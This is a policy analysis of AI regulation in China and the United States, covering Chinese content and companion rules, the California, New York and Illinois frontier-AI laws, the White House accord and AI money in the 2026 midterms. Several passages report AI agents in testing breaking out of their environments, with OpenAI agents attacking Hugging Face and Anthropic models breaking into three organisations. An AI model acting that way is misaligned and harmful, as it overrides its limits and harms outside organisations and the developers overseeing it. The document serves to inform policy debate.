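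Companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime had given their views. Six other agencies joined the CAC in issuing the final text, among them the ministries for science and industry, whose task is to promote AI. The economic motive is plain in the final measures, which contain new articles in favour of innovation, shared computing power and public training data. In the same week, China's premier publicly backed the country's large internet companies, as the newsletter Pekingnology reported. Sun and Zeng infer the companies' influence from the changes to the text, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) also calls it only likely.

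The government gave way on duties that were impossible or expensive to meet, but kept the political restrictions that protected the Party. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that encourages overthrowing the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The final version extended these duties to users. Any service that could influence public opinion still needs a security assessment and a place in the algorithm registry, and inspectors can demand details of its training data.

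Officials could also impose these rules without helping foreign competitors inside China. The measures apply to foreign services that people in China can use, and the CAC can have violators blocked. An American company therefore cannot win Chinese customers with a chatbot that answers questions Chinese chatbots must refuse. Within three weeks of the measures taking effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to offer services.

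### AI companions

China's newest major rules cover AI that imitates a human personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with its user. The CAC published a draft in December 2025. Chinese AI developers discussed it heatedly, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final measures have applied since 15 July 2026.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and that children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services. After every two hours of continuous use, companies must send a reminder to users who show signs of dependence or addiction. If a user appears suicidal, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must also submit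 a safety assessment to the authorities before launching a service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that it has done so.

These duties address concerns about loneliness, addiction and manipulation, but the list of banned content again begins with national security and the socialist system. Economic interests also limit the rules. According to Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), the draft covered a category that included personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots. The final text expressly excludes customer service, work assistants, education and research, provided they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. The government also wants the companion app business to grow. A 2025 policy of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster development of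 these apps, as Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) point out in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*.

The fines under the measures are small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only to violations that harm someone's life or health. For a company with a million users, that is 0.2 yuan per user. The power to suspend a service or keep it out of app stores matters far more than the fines.

### Control, protection and prestige

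The evidence is strongest for control of information as a motive. It explains why officials started with news feeds, and the content bans appear in every major set of rules, including those on AI companions. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* found the same priority in a draft technical standard on generative AI, which covered some cybersecurity risks but mostly content the Party finds objectionable. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and in this context "safety" often means that a chatbot won't criticise the Party.

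Consumer protection is also a real motive, because the Party did not need rules on delivery schedules or children's screen time to censor the news. But protecting consumers and workers also helps keep the country politically stable, since exploited workers may protest and parents may blame the government for a dangerous app. There is less evidence that the rules lead people to trust AI and buy more of it. Chinese officials hope for "healthy development" of the industry, a phrase that opens both the 2023 measures and the 2026 measures on human-like AI. The 2022 provisions on deep synthesis opened instead with the goals of stronger management and socialist values. The change in wording is consistent with the government having become more anxious about growth, though such opening clauses are partly routine.

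Sheehan gave good reasons to doubt that a desire for international standing drove China's early AI rules. A government seeking admiration abroad would be unlikely to start with recommendation algorithms, which were not a major subject of the global AI debate. China's first regulation did not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act and saw going first as a difficulty.

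Prestige has probably become more important since then. On 6 November 2026 China's legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Global Times, another state outlet, quoted a regulator's claim that China had led work on 78 standards (*China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*). Of these, 49 concern particular industries and uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing, where a standard based on Chinese practice could help Chinese companies sell their products. These projects bring China influence abroad without burdening its own developers much.

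### The general law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law that year. A group of legal scholars circulated their own draft, which would have let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases (Zhang and Yang, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*). But the official project stalled, and Changhao Wei found no meaningful news of it in the legislature's committee reports for 2025 (*Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*).

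Officials became more encouraging about a comprehensive AI law during 2026. The legislature promised in March to study the subject further, and in May the State Council planned to speed up work on the law (MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026)). The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster progress in July and again on 3 November. After the November promise, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national law dedicated to AI.

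The delay in passing a general AI law matters because the existing rules come from ministries and agencies. These rules bind companies, but an agency can impose only small fines on its own authority. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, 2026), by two Chinese legal scholars, recommends turning some of the rules into higher-level law so that regulators can enforce them better. But it says the immediate priority is to remove barriers to AI development, and that a general law should wait until conditions are right.

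Economic interest is therefore one likely cause of the delay, but not a proven one. Regulators may also prefer narrow rules because they can replace them quickly, as they did after ChatGPT appeared. Measures that help the industry can move fast. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft guidance on data rules to promote AI innovation and gave the public ten days to comment (Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026)). Guidance is much easier to issue than a law, so the comparison shows only where officials feel some urgency.

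### Loss of control in official plans

Chinese officials have mentioned human control of AI for years. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and a government-backed committee published ethical norms in 2021 saying that humans should stay in control. In 2024, a national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework listed AI escaping human control as a possible future risk. None of these texts required developers to stop a dangerous project.

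In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, promised safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* describes the plan as one of the most complete attempts yet to prevent loss of control. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose dangers, accidents and security flaws.

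That description goes further than Wang's reported remarks, which do not mention loss of control. He also promised transition periods, regulatory sandboxes in which companies could experiment and make mistakes, and continued support for open AI development until 2030. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* cites Bloomberg's view that Beijing was seeking a balance. The plan had only been announced, and its effect will depend partly on whether the standards are mandatory, since many Chinese standards are only recommendations.

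One set of binding measures, issued in spring 2026, already comes closer to regulating research itself. It requires organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work. Outside experts must also examine certain projects that could strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. These reviews could lead a developer to reconsider an experiment, but the measures set no limit on a model's capability.

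In October 2026 the government published its most specific proposal on frontier models, draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including model weights and source code. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the controls would restrict the core technology of models that were trained on sensitive data and have at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They would also cover models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on infrastructure.

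The controls would not stop a Chinese company from building such a model. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, up to five times the proposed threshold, and it could still train and sell them in China. The controls also would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and other open-source exports could receive automatic licences, so a terrorist could still download a powerful model. The proposal is part of a wider list that includes solar and biomedical technology, where the obvious aim is to protect a commercial lead. Like the nuclear powers in their approach to non-proliferation, China would limit what others can obtain while it keeps developing the technology itself.

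### Is the safety language diplomacy?

A sceptic could explain most of these statements without assuming that Beijing fears losing control of AI. Talk of shared dangers makes China look responsible to countries that distrust the United States, and it gives Chinese officials something to discuss with Washington. Wang's announcement came less than six weeks after the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue, and three days before the legislature ratified the new international organisation. He called AI safety a global challenge that no country could solve alone.

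Diplomacy is a less convincing explanation for Chen's appeal because his ministry handles domestic security and has its own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and leaks. But it also has reasons to want more power over technology companies, so his appeal does not prove that he fears an uncontrollable system. Official concern would be easier to believe if the government visibly gave something up to reduce this particular risk. As of early December, it was not publicly known to have delayed or restricted the training of a frontier model for this reason.

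China's AI regulations force companies to change their products, file documents and wait for approval, whether or not the Party considers itself bound. For companies, then, Sheehan is right to reject the view of some foreign analysts that the regulations are meaningless because the Party can ignore its own rules. That objection has more force against a rule meant to restrain the state, such as a limit on military AI, since no Chinese court or regulator could enforce such a rule against the Party leadership.

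### A rival with rules of its own

China regulates its AI developers, though the racing objection often treats it as the competitor that will not. Chinese developers work under content controls and licensing that few American companies would accept, and they have still narrowed the gap with the United States. The Straits Times reported significant further progress in the summer of 2026. Rules on what companies may offer the public are therefore compatible with rapid progress in AI. China might have advanced faster without them, but its leaders evidently thought political control was worth the possible delay.

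The Chinese government does not accept the costs of every kind of AI rule. When the 2023 draft measures threatened to hold the industry back, it removed the most expensive duties within three months. The final measures also exempt models that the public cannot use, so a company can train a far more powerful system and test it internally without being subject to them. The American systems that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were also still in internal testing.

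China's censorship of chatbots at home does not strengthen the United States, but a Chinese limit on AI training might. A Chinese leader who expected the United States to keep racing would have the same reason to reject such a limit as an American president who expected China to keep racing.

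## American frontier AI laws and the companies that came to support them

The first American laws on frontier AI came from California, New York and Illinois, because Congress had not passed one. These laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none lets a regulator keep a dangerous model off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the strictest of the three.

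### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their content. The California and New York laws cover models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. All three states place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

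Such a developer must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and then follow it. SB 53 defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it does not cover a military system that works as intended.

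Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. California and New York require a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models that developers use internally. The EU's AI Act is less clear about models that have not reached the market.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended 2026 | July 2026 |
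| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

The laws set no minimum level of safety. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its own safety plan. The Illinois audits have no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but they check only whether the developer followed its plan. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of the campaign group Secure AI says a company could keep all its promises, pass its audit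 and still release something risky.

### How the bills became weaker

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The penalty for a first offence could have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which is $100 million for a model that needed $1 billion of computing. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, SB 1047 became the main target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that it might hold back innovation.

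Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how legislators scaled back even this narrower bill to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed independent audits, although the experts had stressed the value of independent evaluation, and dropped protection for contractors who report dangers.

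New York followed a similar course. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing unsafe models, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with a near copy of SB 53. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and an office to oversee developers, but lost the ban. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that the bill also lost an audit requirement during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

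One of these concessions may have helped foreign rivals. The original New York bill selected companies by their spending on computing power, while the final law selects them by revenue. City & State notes that the original test would have covered more Chinese developers, which generally earn less. American companies therefore got a weaker law that is also less certain to bind their foreign competitors.

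California took up AI audits again in 2026. Several earlier bills had proposed requiring them, but none had become law with the requirement intact, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Business groups had objected that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no agreed standards. Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that address this objection. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which approved organisations assess AI systems.

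The committee had considered a version of SB 813 that would have created a new standards commission, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that its seven members could not master every industry that uses AI. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a scheme run by an existing state agency instead. Developers do not have to take part, but if legislators later want compulsory audits, opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to carry them out.

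### What governors and sponsors stood to gain

Newsom had an economic reason to be careful. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says that the state has 32 of the top 50 AI companies, and that the San Francisco area received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2024. It presents SB 53 as a way to build public trust while the industry grows. California also risked little by acting first, because a company might not escape the law by leaving the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California.

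Newsom, widely seen as a likely presidential candidate, could claim credit for the first American law on frontier AI safety without imposing the burdens that had led him to veto SB 1047. Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026, used the RAISE Act to attack Washington, writing that "the federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made a similar attack when he signed SB 315. If an accident occurred, each governor could also point to the company's broken promises.

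The sponsors gained attention too. Wiener entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress soon after SB 53 became law, and Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress and lost. Hostility to President Trump cannot explain all of the support for these laws, since only five Republican senators in Illinois voted against SB 315 and the state's House of Representatives passed it unanimously.

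### Washington's attempts to replace state laws

Companies and Republican politicians warned that 50 states could write 50 different laws. Federal preemption would prevent this by overriding state laws, but it would leave developers with no safety rules unless Congress wrote its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump could not repeal state laws himself, so he tried to penalize states for passing them. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that his executive order of December 2025 relied on federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported, and Illinois followed in July. The threat evidently did not deter either state, though it may have made others more cautious.

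In June 2026 Trump issued an order on voluntary testing of AI models. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft national law under which licensed organisations would audit large developers twice a year. The draft, described in the committee's 2026 analysis, went further than Illinois's yearly audits because the auditors would also judge whether a developer's safety plan was adequate.

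On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also promised that day never to "stifle" AI.

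Such an accord suits a president who opposes regulation. He can tell worried voters that he has acted without slowing the industry, and he can blame a company that breaks its word. The government may also learn from voluntary testing which models could attack its networks. A national arrangement, even an unenforceable one, makes it easier to argue that state laws are unnecessary. These motives are inferences from what Trump and the companies gained, and the accord may also reflect real alarm about the events of that summer.

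The companies avoided fines and inspections, but they gave up the main advantage of a law, which is that it also binds their competitors. A signatory that keeps its promises has no protection against competitors that break theirs or never signed.

### Did the 2026 incidents change official positions?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could hack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Neither company had intended its models to attack real targets.

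| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The Illinois legislature passes SB 315, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| June | Anthropic's chief executive calls for binding rules, and Trump issues his testing order |
| 6 July | Pritzker signs SB 315 |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the break-ins by its models |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules, and Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |
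| By 14 September | Trump rejects AI guardrails |
| 29 September | Trump and the six companies sign the accord |

The Illinois law and Anthropic's call for binding rules came before the public knew about the incidents, so the incidents cannot explain them. Nor did the incidents give rise to SB 813, which had passed California's Senate by 31 votes to 7 before July. They may have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill. When he did, he said that recent incidents reinforced the need for safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*.

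OpenAI's position changed more. In April its representative told Illinois senators that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that similar state laws could set a national direction. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported a firmer request, about seven weeks after OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Other events could also have contributed. State laws were spreading, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone.

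Trump did not accept compulsory rules. In mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and two weeks later he signed a non-binding accord with companies. The incidents may have sped up the accord, but his June order had already favoured voluntary measures. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which suggests he had come to treat AI as a security matter as well as an economic one.

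The state laws might not have required a report of the Hugging Face attack even if all of them had been in force. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, unless the developer designed the test to provoke that behaviour. Regulators could therefore miss the warning signs of a disaster because nobody has been hurt yet. An earlier version of the bill covered some incidents that caused no harm, but amendments narrowed it.

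### Why companies supported the laws

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic gave a commercial reason as well as a safety one. It argued that competition could push developers to cut back their safety work, and that a law would create a "level playing field". Suppose that proper testing costs two companies, A and B, $30 million each. A company that skips it saves that money and takes $50 million of business from a rival that still tests. If either skips testing, each can expect to lose $40 million through an accident or a loss of public trust. The table shows the payoffs in millions of dollars, with A's first.

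| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0, 0 | −90, 40 |
| **A skips testing** | 40, −90 | −10, −10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies would be better off if a law made them test. But the law must make cheating unprofitable. With a fine of $1 million, if only one company skipped testing, it would still gain $39 million. The small penalties in the state laws will therefore deter cheating only if companies also fear lawsuits, repeated fines or damage to their reputations.

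Companies may also have supported these laws because they wanted a single national rulebook. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said they preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws. Without a federal law, they had reason to want the states to copy one another. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework, and legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Companies could also hope to prevent stricter rules. Bores said that some in the industry had tried to present SB 53 as the ceiling for AI safety rules. DuPont had similar reasons to support a treaty on CFCs once it expected strict American rules.

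The economist George Stigler (1971) offered a less flattering explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, arguing that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, above all to keep out new competitors. A few companies gain a great deal from such a rule, so they lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. Economists call the result regulatory capture.

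Barriers to entry do not explain these state laws well, because developers below $500 million in revenue are exempt from the most expensive duties. Trade groups complained about this exemption in their letter on SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. The changes to the bills are better evidence of capture. Lobbying helped remove audits, reduce fines and end New York's ban on unsafe releases, but it did not produce rules that excluded competitors.

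The danger would grow if leading companies agreed to slow down together. Anthropic has asked for a lawful way for the industry to "pace how we release powerful models". Such an agreement could give researchers time to find dangerous faults, but it could also let the companies earn more from old models without fear that a rival would release a better one. A regulator would have to check that the delay was improving safety and that newcomers could still enter the market.

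In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with moral and commercial motives can support the same rule. When a town bans alcohol sales on Sundays, Baptists support the ban on principle, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, gain customers. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, while the bootleggers quietly help pay for the campaign. SB 53 had a similar mixture of supporters, including the youth-led group Encode, trade unions, children's charities and Anthropic. Anthropic's support helped in a different way, by making it harder to claim that the law would cripple the industry.

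The comparison has limits. Anthropic openly supported the law, which did not ban its competitors' products. Many other companies fought the rules through trade groups such as TechNet, which objected to the audits in Illinois's bill even after OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

Sincere concern probably matters as well, but support for SB 53 is weak evidence of it. Anthropic said the law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, so obeying it required little change. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, went further by proposing that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could increase those dangers. The government could then block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. A company that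 wanted only a uniform rule that was easy to follow would have little reason to propose this. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of sincerity if it kept supporting such a law when one was about to delay its own product.

### What the rules cost

No official estimate covers the cost of complying with all these laws together, but a rough one is possible. Suppose a large developer employs 40 people to write plans, assess risks and report incidents, at $500,000 each per year. Another $8 million for outside tests and audits, and $2 million for lawyers and state fees, brings the total to $30 million a year. If the company would have done two-thirds of this work anyway, the laws add only $10 million.

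| Company's yearly spending | Share taken by all $30m | Share taken by the extra $10m |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| $2 billion | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| $500 million | 6% | 2% |

The leading developers spend billions of dollars a year, so the cost would be small for them even if this estimate were several times too low. It could matter to a company just above the revenue threshold, though such a company might need fewer staff. Fines add little, since a company that received the maximum first fine in all three states would owe $3 million. A business with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 90 minutes.

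Delaying a model's release could cost a company far more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in an extra $6 billion a year, holding it back for a month would postpone $500 million in revenue, almost 17 times the yearly cost of compliance in the example. Unlike Amodei's proposal, the state laws avoid this cost because they do not require anyone's permission to release a model.

### Would safety rules cost America its lead?

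The blogger Scott Alexander (2025) argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose the Race with China* that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. He pointed out that American companies have roughly ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that the rules under discussion would add little to the cost of building a model. He thought selling advanced chips to China was a much greater threat to the American lead. The estimate above supports him on cost. If a developer spent 0.15 per cent less on computing to pay for compliance, a tenfold advantage would shrink to 9.985 to one.

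His argument is less convincing for rules that delay developers rather than raise their expenses. Extra chips cannot make up for a month in which a developer may not train or use its new model. If the American lead is about seven months, as Finke assumes, a two-month halt would use up more than a quarter of it, and repeated halts could use up the rest. The rules that would do most to prevent loss of control are also the most likely to require such halts, so the low cost of SB 53 does not show that stronger rules would also be a small burden.

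A rule that only delays public release would postpone sales, but the developer could still use the model internally and train its successor, so its technical lead might hardly shrink. Such a rule would also leave much of the danger in place, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at the time.

Accidents also delay AI developers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack. OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed American government websites. No regulator ordered either pause, and neither affected a Chinese developer.

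## The 2026 US midterm elections

Governors and state legislators gained attention from their AI safety laws, and the midterms of 3 November 2026 were a first national test of whether such laws also help politicians win elections. Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and the Democrats won control of both. The winners included two candidates who had written state AI laws, but also dozens whose campaigns had support from opponents of strict regulation.

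### Two funding networks

Much of the AI money came from two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. One of them, Leading the Future, was founded in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its large donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

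Public First, run by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, wants stricter rules. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit that opposes freezing state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards (KERA News, 2026). The gift was conditional on the non-profit spending it on public education, not campaigns, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Both networks accept some regulation, such as protections for children online, according to the same article. They disagree mainly about federal preemption.

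NDTV Profit published a count of their results shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that replace state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to act |
| Spending | At least $54m | More than $63m, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

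The spending figures are uncertain. Stan cites a tracker that recorded $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, far less than the $117 million in the table. The networks also paid for other things, including state campaigns, which may explain part of the gap.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's 59 per cent, but this does not show that voters preferred light regulation, because win rates also depend on which races a network enters. If candidates have a 98 per cent chance of winning in a safe seat and a 50 per cent chance in a close race, a network that backs a larger share of safe-seat candidates can expect a higher win rate even if its spending changes no votes.

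| | Candidates in safe seats | Candidates in close races | Expected winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40 | 8 | 43 of 48 |
| Network B | 5 | 12 | 11 of 17 |

Network A looks far more successful only because it chose easier races. The real networks also chose cautiously in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost.

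Donating to a candidate who is certain to win can still be useful, because the candidate may be more willing to listen to the donor later. A bill must pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, so an industry that wants to stop one needs only a few well-placed allies. But these allies are not always reliable. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

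Both networks' advertisements also largely avoided AI policy, as Curi (2026) notes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China, so voters who liked it were not expressing an opinion on safety testing.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that favours regulation, did attack candidates over AI. It spent more than $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, and both lost. These two defeats are weak evidence that the attacks worked, because many Republicans lost that year and Gomez also faced a challenger from the left.

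### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million to help him, including about $15 million from Public First. He came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote.

The result was a poor test of whether voters wanted AI regulation, because Lasher wanted it too. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds that Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from either.

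Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had backed California's SB 53, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. He thinks the backlash to those attacks brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be partly right, but Calvin wants AI regulation to look popular, and Bores also received $19 million of favourable advertising during the campaign.

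Leading the Future may have targeted Bores mainly to influence other politicians. Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in politics, argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior congressman would have little influence on AI law, but that Bores's defeat could warn others not to propose strict rules. On this view, the $8 million was worth spending if it deterred enough of them.

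The warning cost the network funding. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, announced in October that he would not give again. A politician considering an AI bill now knows that the industry may attack the bill's sponsor, but that a rival network may spend twice as much defending the sponsor.

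### The Senate race in South Carolina

Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC spent more to support Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, than they spent on any other general-election candidate. Stan puts the total at $4.8 million, and NDTV Profit puts it at just over $4.1 million. Graham won 46.5 per cent of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

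In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report Carson's claim that the defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". The race does show that AI money could not save a Republican in a bad year, but not that the money or Graham's views on AI caused her defeat. The linked super PAC joined the race in its final weeks, when Graham already looked vulnerable, so her weakness attracted much of the money. Andrews also campaigned on online protection for children and phone-free schools, and Republicans lost ground across the country.

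### Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel

Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. His victory shows that a politician can lead the fight for AI regulation in the industry's home region and still advance his career. But San Francisco is so strongly Democratic that his win is weak evidence about undecided voters elsewhere.

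Colorado's 8th District was a harder test because a Republican had narrowly won it in 2024. Rutinel won it for the Democrats after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. But the Colorado law he is known for was mainly meant to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring, so voters who liked it were not necessarily thinking about loss of control. Rutinel also benefited from the national swing to his party, so a Democrat who had never mentioned AI might also have won.

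Supporting regulation could help Republicans' careers too, or at least not end them. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to, and he won his state Senate race in June.

### How much voters cared

Surveys gave very different answers to this question, largely because they asked it in different ways.

| Survey | What it asked voters | Result |
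|---|---|---|
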